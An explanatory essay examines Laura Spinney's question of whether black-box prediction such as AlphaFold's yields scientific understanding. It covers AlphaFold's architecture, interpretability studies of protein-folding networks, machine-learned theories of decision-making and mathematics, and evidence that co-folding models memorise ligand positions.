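# Laura Spinney on AlphaFold: does accurate black-box prediction give scientific understanding?

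## Spinney's argument and AlphaFold's place in it

Laura Spinney is a British science journalist and novelist who has written for *Nature*, *National Geographic* and *The Economist*. Her book *Pale Rider* (2017) is a history of the 1918 influenza pandemic.

Spinney's *Are we witnessing the dawn of post-theory science?* appeared in *The Observer* on 9 January 2022. She asked whether machine learning, in which computer programs learn patterns from examples, had ended the old routine of hypothesis, prediction and test. One of her two opening examples was AlphaFold, a program from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) that predicts the shapes of proteins. She thinks it predicts very well but explains nothing.

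### Background: proteins, networks, theories

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, of which living things mostly use twenty kinds. The order of the amino acids is the protein's sequence. Inside a cell, the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, the protein's structure, and much of what the protein does depends on this shape. For example, a drug that blocks a protein usually has to fit into a pocket on its surface.

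Structure prediction means working out a protein's final shape from its sequence. It is appealing because biologists can read sequences quickly and cheaply, while determining a structure by experiment is slow. Protein folding is the physical process by which the chain reaches its final shape. Scientists and journalists often blur the two by calling the prediction task "the protein folding problem", but a program can predict the final shape correctly without explaining how the chain reaches it.

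AlphaFold is a neural network, a long mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. The network multiplies the numbers describing its input by weights, adds up the results and passes them through further layers of the same kind to produce a prediction. During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the known answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds the predictions become good, though no programmer has written the rule that produces them. The network is a black box, meaning that people can use and check its outputs but cannot follow how it reaches them.

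By "theory", Spinney means a rule that people can understand, that explains why something happens and predicts new cases. Her question arises because AlphaFold seems to predict without explaining.

### From Newton's apple to the end of theory

Spinney opens with Isaac Newton, who watched an apple fall, worked out a relationship between force, mass and acceleration, F = ma, and used it to predict how other objects would behave. She mistakenly calls this his law about gravity, but it is a law of motion that holds for any force. Newton's law of gravity is F = GMm/r², where M and m are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Setting the two expressions equal gives ma = GMm/r². The apple's mass m cancels, leaving a = GM/r², so a heavy apple and a light one fall with the same acceleration.

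The slip doesn't weaken her argument, and the short derivation is a good example of what she values in a theory. Two short rules together imply a third fact that neither states, and any reader can follow the steps. Such explanations can still be limited. Neither equation explains why masses attract each other, a question on which Newton declined to guess.

Spinney contrasts Newton with Facebook's tools for predicting what its users like and with AlphaFold. Both, she writes, are "completely silent on why they work". That phrase combines two complaints. The first is that AlphaFold does not show why a particular sequence produces a particular structure. The second, which Spinney goes on to make, is that nobody can look inside the program and see its mechanism. Evidence that bears on one complaint may not bear on the other. An engineer might trace every computation inside AlphaFold and still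 learn little about the physics of a folding chain, and a chemist might one day have a complete account of that physics without knowing how AlphaFold computes its predictions.

She then turns to a prediction from 2008. Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*, argued that scientists had so much data, and computers so good at finding relationships in it, that they could stop looking for causes and make do with correlations. CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, quotes his main argument. Anderson wrote that every model simplifies and later proves wrong somewhere. Newton's failed at the scale of atoms, and quantum mechanics was no doubt flawed too. He said physics had drifted into untestable speculation because the experiments that could settle its questions were too expensive. He concluded that the cycle of hypothesis,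 model and test is becoming obsolete where data is plentiful.

According to the Princeton reply, Anderson's main error was in how he treated correlation. He worried that a correlation might be a coincidence. More data solves that problem, but it does not show what causes what. Suppose people who eat spinach have stronger muscles. Spinach might build muscle, people in poor health might dislike spinach, or some syndrome might cause both the weakness and the dislike. Each possibility calls for different advice, and we can tell them apart only with a model and an experiment.

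This objection is weaker against AlphaFold than against most uses of big data. Biochemists had shown decades earlier that, for many proteins, the sequence largely determines the structure, so the direction of causation was already known when DeepMind began. AlphaFold is therefore a favourable case for Anderson. If a black box can replace theory anywhere, it should be able to do so where experiments have already established the direction of causation.

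Spinney grants that Anderson saw something real. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, told her that researchers had "leapfrogged" their own ability to write theories useful for describing what they now observe. Even so, she judges the announcement of theory's death premature, and gives three reasons why theory survives:

- AI systems are fallible, and they take on the bias of the data that people feed them.
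- People dislike a black box and want to know why.
- There may be plenty of theory of the traditional, graspable kind that nobody has found yet.

These reasons differ greatly in strength. Fallibility counts against a program only while it does worse than the theory it would replace, and Dayan himself thinks the problem of bias can be overcome. The wish to know why is a fact about people, and by itself it does not show that science would go wrong if the wish went unmet, though doctors and drug designers may have practical reasons for it. The claim about undiscovered theory is the only one of the three about the world, and it could be true even if machines never made mistakes and nobody minded their opacity.

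Some early readers thought the question was overblown. A blog post published the same day, *Is the Rhetoric of AI just a Cover for Big Tech?* (2022), called the essay sensationalism that played on common anxieties. The newsletter *Post theory science* (2022) compared machine learning to the microscope, as another tool that lets scientists test larger theories. The comparison overlooks Spinney's concern, because optics explains why a microscope's image resembles the specimen, and she finds no such explanation in AlphaFold.

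The blogger ctwardy passes on a better objection from a colleague, Richard de Rozario, who considers "theory-free science" a category error. Prediction is one product of science, but science is also the framework in which people test predictions and correct theories. AlphaFold's history fits this description. Its reputation rests on a contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). As Randolph explains in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, the organisers compare computed structures with experimental ones that have not yet been released. Predictions were still tested against experiment, but they no longer came from a hypothesis that anyone could state.

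### A network that improved a theory

Spinney's contrasting example comes from psychology, where researchers used a black box to help repair a theory instead of replacing it. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known account of how people choose between gambles. Spinney reports that Princeton psychologist Tom Griffiths and his group trained a neural network on people's decisions in about 10,000 choice problems and used it to find where prospect theory fails.

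Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues reported the study in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). They presented people with 9,831 problems, each a choice between two gambles, and paid each participant according to one of their choices, picked at random. Earlier datasets had fewer than 300 problems. The team then ordered theories of choice from most to least restrictive.

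In the simplest model, a gamble is worth its expected value, Σxᵢpᵢ, which is the sum of each payoff x multiplied by its probability p. An even chance of $100 is then worth $50, and nobody should prefer a certain $40. Many people do, so expected utility theory replaces the payoff with a subjective value u(x), which typically rises more slowly as the sums get larger. Prospect theory also replaces the probability with a subjective weight π(p). Peterson and colleagues had small neural networks learn the best-fitting curves for u and π, and left the rest of the equation unchanged. Their most flexible model was a network with no psychological assumptions, which took both gambles as input and returned the probability that a person would choose the first.

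| Model | How it values a gamble | Problems where it matched the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned u | Σu(xᵢ)pᵢ | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned u and π | Σu(xᵢ)π(pᵢ) | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Blends two versions of u and two of π, depending on both gambles | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | No fixed formula | 84.81% |

The unconstrained network is a complete black box, and Peterson and colleagues concede that it offers limited psychological insight. It was useful as a benchmark, because the gap between prospect theory's accuracy of 82.33% and the network's 84.81% is an estimate of how much regularity in people's choices the theory misses. The team found that the gap was widest for pairs of gambles in which every outcome of one beats every outcome of the other, and for pairs that set a likely loss against high uncertainty. They then built the mixture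 model in the table, hypothesizing that people switch strategies depending on the problem. It closes about three-quarters of the gap, needs less data than the unconstrained network, and consists of curves that a psychologist can interpret. One of its two utility curves shows the familiar aversion to losses.

The result supports Spinney's claim that there are still graspable theories to be found, and it shows one way to find them. Griffiths and others have since used the same method on games of strategy. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making* (2025), they analysed more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games, trained a network that predicted those decisions better than the leading theories did, and then modified the network to get an interpretable model.

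A complication emerged after Spinney wrote. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks trained on Griffiths's data, which came from paid online workers, could predict choices that other researchers had recorded in the laboratory. Networks trained on either dataset predicted the other poorly. The online participants had chosen more randomly, most clearly when one gamble was plainly better. Thomas and colleagues accounted for more than half of the discrepancy by adding a simple model of noise to the laboratory-trained network, in which some participants merely guessed.

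The cases where the Princeton network had exposed a weakness in prospect theory also included gambles with one plainly better option. Inattentive participants, rather than the theory, may therefore account for some of that weakness. The dataset was more than thirty times larger than its predecessors, but its size did not prevent this problem. A comparison with other data, guided by the psychologists' existing idea of a dominated gamble, revealed it. Spinney's point about fallibility therefore applies to the Princeton work, which she presents as a success.

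### Does finding a rule take human intuition?

Spinney claims that undiscovered theory remains, and also that arriving at a general rule takes human intuition. These claims are separate, since a machine might find the missing theories too. She herself raised a case that is awkward for the second claim, with comment from the mathematician Christian Stump of Ruhr University Bochum. A month before her essay, *Nature* had published Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, in which DeepMind and several university mathematicians used neural networks to arrive at new theorems.

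One of the theorems is about knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot by invariants, quantities that stay the same however one deforms the loop without cutting it. Some invariants come from algebra, among them a whole number called the signature, σ. Others come from the geometry of the space around the knot. The team suspected a link between the two families and trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. It succeeded far too often for chance. They then measured how strongly the output responded to small changes in each input, and three numbers stood out. The mathematicians combined these three into a new quantity, the "natural slope", and conjectured that twice the signature stays close to it:

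|2σ − slope| < c₁·vol + c₂

Here vol is the knot's volume and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The conjecture agreed with several large datasets but was false. The team constructed counterexamples from a special family of braids. They then changed the right-hand side to c·vol/inj³, where inj is the injectivity radius, another geometric quantity, and proved the new version.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that very little of this was machine intuition. *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (Davis, 2021) breaks the knot work into eleven steps, only two of which used machine learning. People chose the dozen or so candidate invariants, devised the slope, wrote the conjecture, disproved its first version, corrected it and proved it. The network showed that three of the inputs predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, and Davis thinks ordinary statistics would have done as well. He credits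 the network with a larger part in the other result, on the symmetries of permutations, where it drew attention to a feature that the mathematicians had not expected to matter. These two results are therefore a weak counterexample to Spinney's claim, because the networks narrowed the search but people still formed the rules.

Results from 2026 look much stronger. In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved were settled by counterexamples, not proofs. He expected his remarks to become outdated quickly, and they did. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers from 1859. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel,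 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and that no human has read it. Alpöge estimates that a readable version would exceed 250,000 pages.

However, proving a statement is a different achievement from finding one worth proving, and the Riemann proof is an achievement of the first kind. Bernhard Riemann supplied the hypothesis, and generations of mathematicians established its importance by deriving results that would follow if it were true. Claude's success shows that proof no longer depends on human insight, but it is not evidence about who or what can come up with the next hypothesis of that quality.

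Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that choosing questions is the mathematician's main remaining duty, even if machines are good at it. He reasons that every true theorem is equally true, so a theorem's significance comes from the value people place on it, and no machine can settle what matters to them. This gives humans a secure role in mathematics, but the argument applies only partly to biology, because a community can decide that protein folding is worth explaining but not whether a proposed rule explains it.

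Spinney's broader claim that there is graspable theory left to find holds up fairly well here. Pagel expects the Riemann proof to contain unknown links between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where they are in its 17 million lines. Mathematicians can now trust the result but have yet to extract most of the understanding from it, much as Spinney described biologists in 2022. Mathematicians have firmer grounds for trust, because Lean verifies each step of the reasoning, whereas biologists can check AlphaFold only by comparing its output with experiment.

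### AlphaFold since 2022

When Spinney wrote, AlphaFold had "yet to make its impact felt", though she noted that many people were convinced it would change medicine. In 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold2, the version that had dominated CASP in 2020. That year the company also released a third version, which predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and potential drugs as well. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's free *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* held over 260 million predictions by September 2026. That month's additions included thousands of paired viral proteins, for research on viruses with pandemic potential.

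AlphaFold's effect on medicine is harder to identify. Randolph mentions work towards a malaria vaccine and efforts to engineer hardier crops. Both use AlphaFold's predictions, but the research still has to succeed by other means. AlphaFold has had a large effect on how biologists work, but its effect on patients is less direct than enthusiasts expected in 2022.

In the summer of 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Some members, including Jumper, had left the company, and others had moved to different projects at Google or to Isomorphic Labs, its drug-discovery offshoot. A spokesperson told Randolph that many of these moves were more than a year old. John Moult, the computational biologist who co-founded CASP, was not surprised. He said DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and had succeeded at it.

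Moult called structure prediction "largely solved" in 2020, but he counts "a whole string" of related problems as not fully solved. Many proteins work as parts of larger molecular machines and switch between several shapes as they do so. Researchers still struggle to predict those shapes and how other molecules will bind to the proteins. A single predicted structure, however accurate, leaves many questions about what a protein does unanswered.

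## How AlphaFold reaches a prediction, and what can be seen inside it

Researchers can study AlphaFold's computation by taking the program apart, although Spinney wrote that you can't "lift a curtain and peer into the mechanism". But what they find doesn't necessarily explain how a protein folds.

A theory of folding would have to explain which forces favour the final shape and how the chain finds it so quickly. The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in the late 1960s why the speed is puzzling. If a chain has 100 amino acids and each can take only three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Trying them all at ten trillion shapes a second would take more than 10²⁷ years. Yet many proteins fold in less than a second, so something must guide the chain.

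AlphaFold was trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures. Each one shows a protein's finished shape, but not how the protein folded into it. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes two traditions in structure prediction. Some researchers simulate the physical forces, which is attractive in theory but too demanding even for proteins of moderate size. Others look for clues in evolution. AlphaFold 2 relies mainly on evolutionary clues, within a design that reflects the geometry of proteins.

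### From a sequence to a structure

AlphaFold 2 begins by searching databases for related proteins in other organisms. It lines up their sequences position by position to produce a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). It also uses the known structures of a few related proteins when they are available.

The relatives are useful because two amino acids that touch in the folded protein often mutate together. Suppose position 5 holds lysine, which has a positive charge, and position 14 holds glutamate, which has a negative one. If they touch, the attraction between them helps to hold the protein together. A mutation from lysine to glutamate at position 5 would put two negative charges side by side and weaken the protein. A further mutation from glutamate to lysine at position 14 would restore the attraction. Natural selection therefore tends to preserve matched pairs, as in this invented alignment:

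| Organism | Position 5 | Position 8 | Position 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lysine (+) | leucine | glutamate (−) |
| B | lysine (+) | valine | glutamate (−) |
| C | glutamate (−) | leucine | lysine (+) |
| D | glutamate (−) | valine | lysine (+) |

Mutual information measures how much one position reveals about another:

I = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a) and p(b) are the frequencies of amino acids a and b at their positions, and p(a,b) is the frequency of the combination. For positions 5 and 14, only two combinations occur, each with frequency ½. If the positions varied independently, each combination would have frequency ¼. The sum is 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit, so the amino acid at either position determines the one at the other. For positions 5 and 8, all four combinations occur equally often and the sum is zero. The alignment therefore suggests that positions 5 and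 14 touch, although they are nine places apart in the chain.

Four sequences are weak evidence. Organisms A and B may have inherited their pair from a recent common ancestor, and two positions can vary together without touching if both touch a third. During training, Jumper and colleagues hid random entries in the alignments and had the network fill them in, so that it would learn such relationships from the data. They did not program a particular statistic to distinguish direct contact from these other causes.

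The alignment then passes through the trunk, a series of 48 blocks with the same design. The trunk also maintains the pair representation, a table with a vector of numbers for every pair of amino acids. Each block uses the alignment to update the pair representation and uses the pair representation to adjust how it processes the alignment.

Each block also updates the vectors for pairs of positions, using triangles of three positions. The distances between any three points satisfy the triangle inequality, d(i,k) ≤ d(i,j) + d(j,k). If positions 5 and 14 are 6 ångströms apart (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), and so are positions 14 and 30, then positions 5 and 30 can be at most 12 Å apart. The designers arranged the arithmetic so that the vectors for two sides of a triangle help to update the vector for the third. They left the details to training and did not write the inequality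 itself into the program.

The structure module then produces coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them using the pair representation. It allows the links between neighbours to break so that it can adjust every part of the protein at once. A real chain cannot break and rejoin this way, so these movements do not show how the protein folds.

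AlphaFold 2 then feeds its results back through the network, a procedure called recycling, for four passes in all. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, the pLDDT. According to *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, the network learns to estimate this score by training on a target, which is the percentage of short distances between atoms that the prediction reproduces, averaged over tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If a prediction reproduces 60%, 80%, 90% and 98% of these distances at the four tolerances, the target is 82. DeepMind calls scores from 70 to 90 high and scores above 90 very high.

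At the 2020 CASP contest, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

AlphaFold 3 processes the alignment more briefly and mainly processes the pair representation, in a trunk called the Pairformer. It replaces the structure module with a diffusion module, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise in steps. The diffusion module can also place DNA, RNA and ligands (molecules, such as drugs, that bind to a protein).

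### How much theory went into the design

Spinney called AlphaFold "theory-free". In *The Immortal Science of ML*, the philosopher Mel Andrews (2025) argues that no machine learning is theory-free. Learning from data means extending a pattern from observed cases to new ones, and observations alone don't determine which pattern to extend. Andrews supports this with David Hume's analysis of induction and the "no free lunch" theorems. Roughly, if every way the world could behave is equally likely, no learning method does better on new cases than any other, so a method succeeds only when its assumptions suit the problem.

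AlphaFold is Andrews's main example, and the steps above support the argument. The alignment is informative only because proteins share ancestors and selection removes harmful mutations. The triangle updates depend on the geometry of space. The designers also chose how to score errors during training, giving heavy weight to the orientation of each amino acid. They judged the results against structures that experimenters had determined with the help of existing theory.

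Andrews contrasts this with a popular way of plotting gene activity, which compresses measurements with hundreds of thousands of dimensions into a two-dimensional plot. Advocates praise the method for being free of human assumptions. Computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on data with a known shape. The resulting plot obscured that shape and showed groupings that did not exist.

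Andrews counts Spinney among the commentators who expect machine learning to displace theory. This is unfair, because her essay calls the announcement of theory's death premature. The two also use the word "theory" differently. Andrews uses it for any background knowledge about the subject, and in that sense "theory-free" is plainly wrong. Spinney means a rule that people can grasp and that explains why something happens. The knowledge in AlphaFold's design applies to proteins in general. It does not explain why one sequence forms a bundle of helices and another a flat sheet, a distinction the network learned to make in training.

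Winsberg, in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, can therefore cite AlphaFold as a breakthrough that needed no simple, elegant theory, without contradicting Andrews. Jumper and colleagues' tests of AlphaFold 2 support Winsberg. After the network predicts a structure, conventional equations for the forces between atoms adjust it to remove physically impossible details, but they found that this did not make the predictions more accurate. The network's structures also include hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that hold helices and sheets together, though nobody gave it a formula for them. If AlphaFold contains a rule for how sequence determines shape, the rule is somewhere in the weights.

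### Looking inside the trunk

Anyone with a network's weights can read every number in it, but working out what the numbers mean is hard. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to do this by studying a trained model's internal computations, often by altering them and observing how the output changes.

DeepMind had begun such work before Spinney wrote. Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks, to turn the trunk's internal state at that point into a structure. Over four passes, this gave 192 intermediate structures for each protein. For a bacterial protein called LmrP, the correct structure appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, the network kept rearranging the helices and strands through nearly all the blocks. The order of these intermediate structures need not match the order in which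 a protein folds in a cell, although viewed in succession they look like a film of folding.

Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, went further and intervened in the computation. They studied three models related to AlphaFold: OpenFold, a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2; Boltz-1, which resembles AlphaFold 3; and ESMFold, which replaces the alignment with a language model trained on protein sequences. They looked at two common motifs, the alpha helix and the beta hairpin. An alpha helix is a coil, and a beta hairpin is a pair of strands that run side by side in opposite directions, joined by a short loop.

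The team ran a "donor" protein containing a hairpin through the network and saved the internal vectors for the hairpin. They then ran a "target" protein containing helices and replaced the vectors for its helical region with the donor's. They also did the reverse, putting helices into hairpins. In about 40% of some 10,000 experiments, the target's predicted structure took on the donor's motif.

Next they repeated the successful swaps in one block at a time. Swapping the vectors that represent single amino acids worked only in the first eight or so blocks. Swapping the pair representation began to work around block 25 and, in ESMFold and OpenFold, worked best near block 35. When the team cut the connection from the single amino acids to the pairs during the early blocks, the early swaps stopped working. Early blocks evidently copy information about the amino acids into the pair representation,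 and later blocks turn it into geometry.

Part of what the early blocks copy is electric charge. To find how the network represents charge, Lu and colleagues averaged the vectors of positively charged amino acids (s̄₊) and those of negatively charged ones (s̄₋), and took the direction from one average to the other:

v = (s̄₊ − s̄₋) / ‖s̄₊ − s̄₋‖

Adding a multiple of v to an amino acid's vector makes it more like that of a positively charged amino acid, and subtracting has the opposite effect. In real hairpins, opposite charges on facing strands often help hold the strands together. The team took regions with two helices and, without changing the sequence, shifted the vectors in one helix towards positive charge and those in the other towards negative. This produced hairpins in all three models, mostly when the team made the change in early blocks.

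Almost any large disturbance might break up a helix, so the team ran controls. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge in ESMFold pushed them about 10 Å further apart, while opposite charges drew helices closer together. In small proteins, the distance changed smoothly with the strength of the intervention in all three models. These results are good evidence that the networks use charge in a chemically sensible way, but weaker evidence that they calculate electrical forces, because a network that had only learned which charges tend to face each other in the PDB might respond the same way.

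In late blocks, the team could calculate the distance between two amino acids from the pair representation with a linear formula, which accounted for about 90% of the variation in distance. When they shifted the vectors towards a distance of 5.5 Å, typical of facing strands, hairpins formed again. They could also translate one model's pair representation into another's and make the swap across models, though this worked less often. The three networks seem to represent proteins internally in similar ways.

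However, helices and hairpins are small, local motifs. Lu and colleagues worked with regions of 12 to 25 amino acids, and contacts between distant parts of a large protein may depend on other mechanisms. The altered structures also had low confidence scores, and the team could not find sequences that would fold into them, so some may be impossible as real proteins.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, tried to describe ESMFold's trunk more broadly. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each internal vector as a combination of a few "features" from thousands. A language model then named each feature based on where it was active, using labels such as "long-range tertiary contact". Of the features in the pair representation that the team could classify as geometry or sequence, 91% were geometric.

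The team then traced which features in earlier blocks influence features in later ones, and reported that known biochemistry supports about 73% of these links. For example, a feature for the amino acid leucine influences one for contacts between distant parts of the chain, as expected, since leucine tends to sit in a protein's core, where distant parts meet. One unsupported link runs from a feature for glycine and histidine to one for disulfide bonds, which only cysteine can form.

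The 73% comes from an automatic check that compares the features' names, which a language model wrote, with lists of keywords, some of them broad. The figure is hard to judge without the pass rate for randomly paired names, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the links need further verification. Their causal test is more informative. Switching off a feature changed the one it supposedly influenced 1.42 times as much as a matched control did, or 1.64 times within the pair representation. Their measurement of distance also differs from Lu's, perhaps because the two teams sampled different proteins. A linear formula accounted for only 67% of the variation at the end of ESMFold's trunk.

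### Evolutionary clues or learned physics

Lu's and Liu's teams both studied programs related to AlphaFold, not AlphaFold itself. In *AlphaInterp*, Feldman and Skolnick (2026) examined AlphaFold 3 directly, using 400 proteins whose structures had appeared after its training data ended. They measured accuracy by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how closely a predicted fold matches the true one. The mean score fell from 0.94 with alignments to 0.54 without them, and the drop affected familiar kinds of protein as well as unfamiliar ones.

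AlphaFold 3 needs surprisingly few related sequences to predict a protein's structure. When it had only five moderately different ones, the similarity of its predictions to those it made from full alignments averaged 0.88, and with ten it averaged 0.92. Even one distantly related sequence improved the prediction considerably, while near-copies of the protein hardly helped and sequences from unrelated proteins did not help at all.

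A single relative cannot show that two positions vary together, so the reasoning in the invented alignment above cannot fully explain AlphaFold's predictions. Feldman and Skolnick suggest that amino acids which stay the same in a distant relative mark the positions the fold depends on. With one distant relative, AlphaFold 3 recovered 67.5% of the long-range contacts between unchanged positions, compared with 31.5% with one nearly identical sequence. Feldman and Skolnick compare the program to a fold-recognition system, which matches a sequence to a type of structure it already has on record. Such matching would also help explain why AlphaFold 3 often predicts the same fold after damaging mutations.

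In another experiment, Feldman and Skolnick took the late pair representation from a nearly perfect prediction and inserted it into the computation for unrelated proteins that AlphaFold 3 had predicted badly. AlphaFold 3's distance estimates became more certain, even though the information came from a different protein. The two conclude that AlphaFold 3 solves the prediction problem in a way that does not reflect how proteins fold. A real protein chain folds without a sequence alignment. ESMFold also predicts structures without one, but its language model was trained on a vast collection of natural sequences.

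AlphaFold 2 could still have learned some physics even though it depends on related proteins. Jumper and colleagues had suggested that it needs the alignment to find roughly the right structure, but that the later refinement depends on the alignment much less. That refinement might use something like an energy function, a rule that assigns an energy to every arrangement of a protein's atoms. Proteins tend to settle into low-energy arrangements, so an accurate energy function would come close to a theory in Spinney's sense if people could extract and understand it.

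Walker, Fujimura and colleagues (2025), in *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, looked for signs of one in AlphaFold 2's outputs. LC8 is a small protein that binds short stretches of many others. AlphaFold 2 placed nearly every candidate on LC8, including sequences known not to bind, but its confidence scores separated most binders from non-binders. For predictions with two copies of the partner, no score explained more than a tenth of the variation in measured binding strength across all 108 cases. Among 18 similar cases, the best score explained about 60%.

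Walker and colleagues considered three explanations for how AlphaFold 2 predicts structures. It might have memorised structures, learned the true energy function, or learned an inaccurate one that agrees with the true one only near stable structures. They judged how likely each of nine observations would be under each explanation, and added up the results in decibels, where every 10 decibels multiplies the odds by ten. The total favoured the inaccurate energy function over memorisation by 86 decibels, or about 400 million to one.

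Those odds are far too high for evidence of this kind, because the likelihoods are the researchers' own estimates and two closely related observations supply 40 of the 86 decibels. The pattern does fit their explanation, though. An energy function whose errors vary with the kind of sequence would correlate with binding strength within a group of similar cases but not across a mixed set. Training on the PDB, which consists largely of stable structures, would naturally produce such a function. It would be unreliable for the unstable shapes that a folding chain passes through before it reaches a stable one.

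## Hidden bias and brittleness in AlphaFold's predictions

Spinney's first reason for expecting theory to survive was that AI systems are fallible and biased. Unnamed critics in her essay warn that machine learning can pick up spurious correlations, and the philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli calls the data landscape "incredibly skewed". Spinney adds that researchers thought AlphaFold was more reliable where experimental data exist.

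Spinney's examples of bias, from Google's search engine and Amazon's hiring tools, involve social prejudice. A hiring program trained on a company's past decisions can learn to repeat the company's discrimination. AlphaFold's problem is uneven coverage. The structures in the PDB are mostly accurate, but biologists have studied some molecules far more than others. A program trained on these structures may do well on popular molecules and badly on neglected ones, and its average score won't reveal the difference if the test cases are just as uneven.

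The imbalance is clear among proteins with bound ligands. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 2,600 such complexes that the PDB released between October 2021 and January 2025, leaving out near-duplicates. Even so, 171 of them contained the same enzyme from the Covid-19 virus, bound to different small molecules, and another 136 contained protein kinases, a family of enzymes that drug companies often target.

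### Familiar and unfamiliar complexes

Škrinjar and colleagues used this collection to test four co-folding models: AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and Protenix. Co-folding models predict a protein's structure together with that of a molecule bound to it. None of the four had been trained on structures released after September 2021, so none of the complexes in the collection were in their training data.

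A prediction counted as a success if it met two conditions. It had to reproduce the contacts between protein and ligand, with a score above 0.8 out of 1, and the ligand's atoms had to lie close to their true positions, with a root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) below 2 Å:

RMSD = √(Σdᵢ² / N)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom i, and N is the number of atoms.

The team also scored how closely each complex resembled its nearest match in the training data, from 0 to 100. The score is the percentage of the binding pocket that the two complexes share, multiplied by the overlap between their ligands in shape and chemical features. If 80% of the pocket's amino acids match and the ligands overlap by half, the score is 80 × 0.5 = 40. The score is therefore low when a familiar drug binds in a new pocket or when a ligand binds in a familiar pocket in a new way. Three-quarters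 of the ligands scored above 50, so most newly published complexes resemble old ones.

All four models succeeded more often as similarity rose. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 succeeded for 26 of 90 ligands (28.9%) on complexes with a similarity below 20. *Pearl* (2025), a company's report on a rival model, gives AlphaFold 3's success rate on the whole benchmark as 74.4%, but defines success differently.

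A further test by Škrinjar's team makes it unlikely that unfamiliar complexes are simply harder to predict. They ran a docking program, which tries out positions for a ligand and scores each one with approximate physical rules. When they gave it the protein in its true bound shape, it did about equally well at every level of similarity. AlphaFold 3 modelled the protein's pocket well in 92% of cases, and its typical error was to put the ligand in the wrong position within a familiar pocket.

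The team also tried plain copying. They took the most similar complex in the training data, transferred its ligand's position to the new complex and tidied up the result. This came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy on familiar complexes. The comparison favours copying, because the team needed the true structure to choose the best complex to copy, but it shows that predicting such cases well requires little knowledge of chemistry. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise ligand positions.

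More data of the same kind did not solve the problem. Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1, was trained on more than 25,000 additional PDB entries. More of the test complexes had a close match in its training data, but it did no better than Boltz-1 on those without one. This supports Leonelli's objection, which was about the distribution of the data rather than its amount.

The weakness may be temporary. Isomorphic Labs (2026), which developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, acknowledges the gap and says that its new system, IsoDDE, more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar group. Clinical Laboratory International, a trade magazine, reports 50% for IsoDDE and 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. IsoDDE still fails on half of these cases, but its results suggest that black boxes can become more accurate on cases unlike their training data.

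### Destroying the binding site

A model that has learned the physics of ligand binding should change its prediction when the causes of binding are removed. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds the small molecule ATP. ATP carries negative charges, and positively charged amino acids in the binding pocket help hold it in place. The complex was in the training data, and AlphaFold 3 predicted ATP's position to within 0.2 Å.

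The team then changed the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP, in three different ways. They replaced them all with glycine, which has almost no side chain, and so removed most of the attractions. They replaced them all with phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and should fill the pocket. Finally, they replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity, using a standard measure of dissimilarity:

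d = √[(Δp/σₚ)² + (Δv/σᵥ)²]

Δp and Δv are the differences in polarity and volume between the two amino acids, and σₚ and σᵥ are the standard deviations of those differences. By this measure, for example, the small glycine is a suitable replacement for the long, positively charged lysine (d = 3.54).

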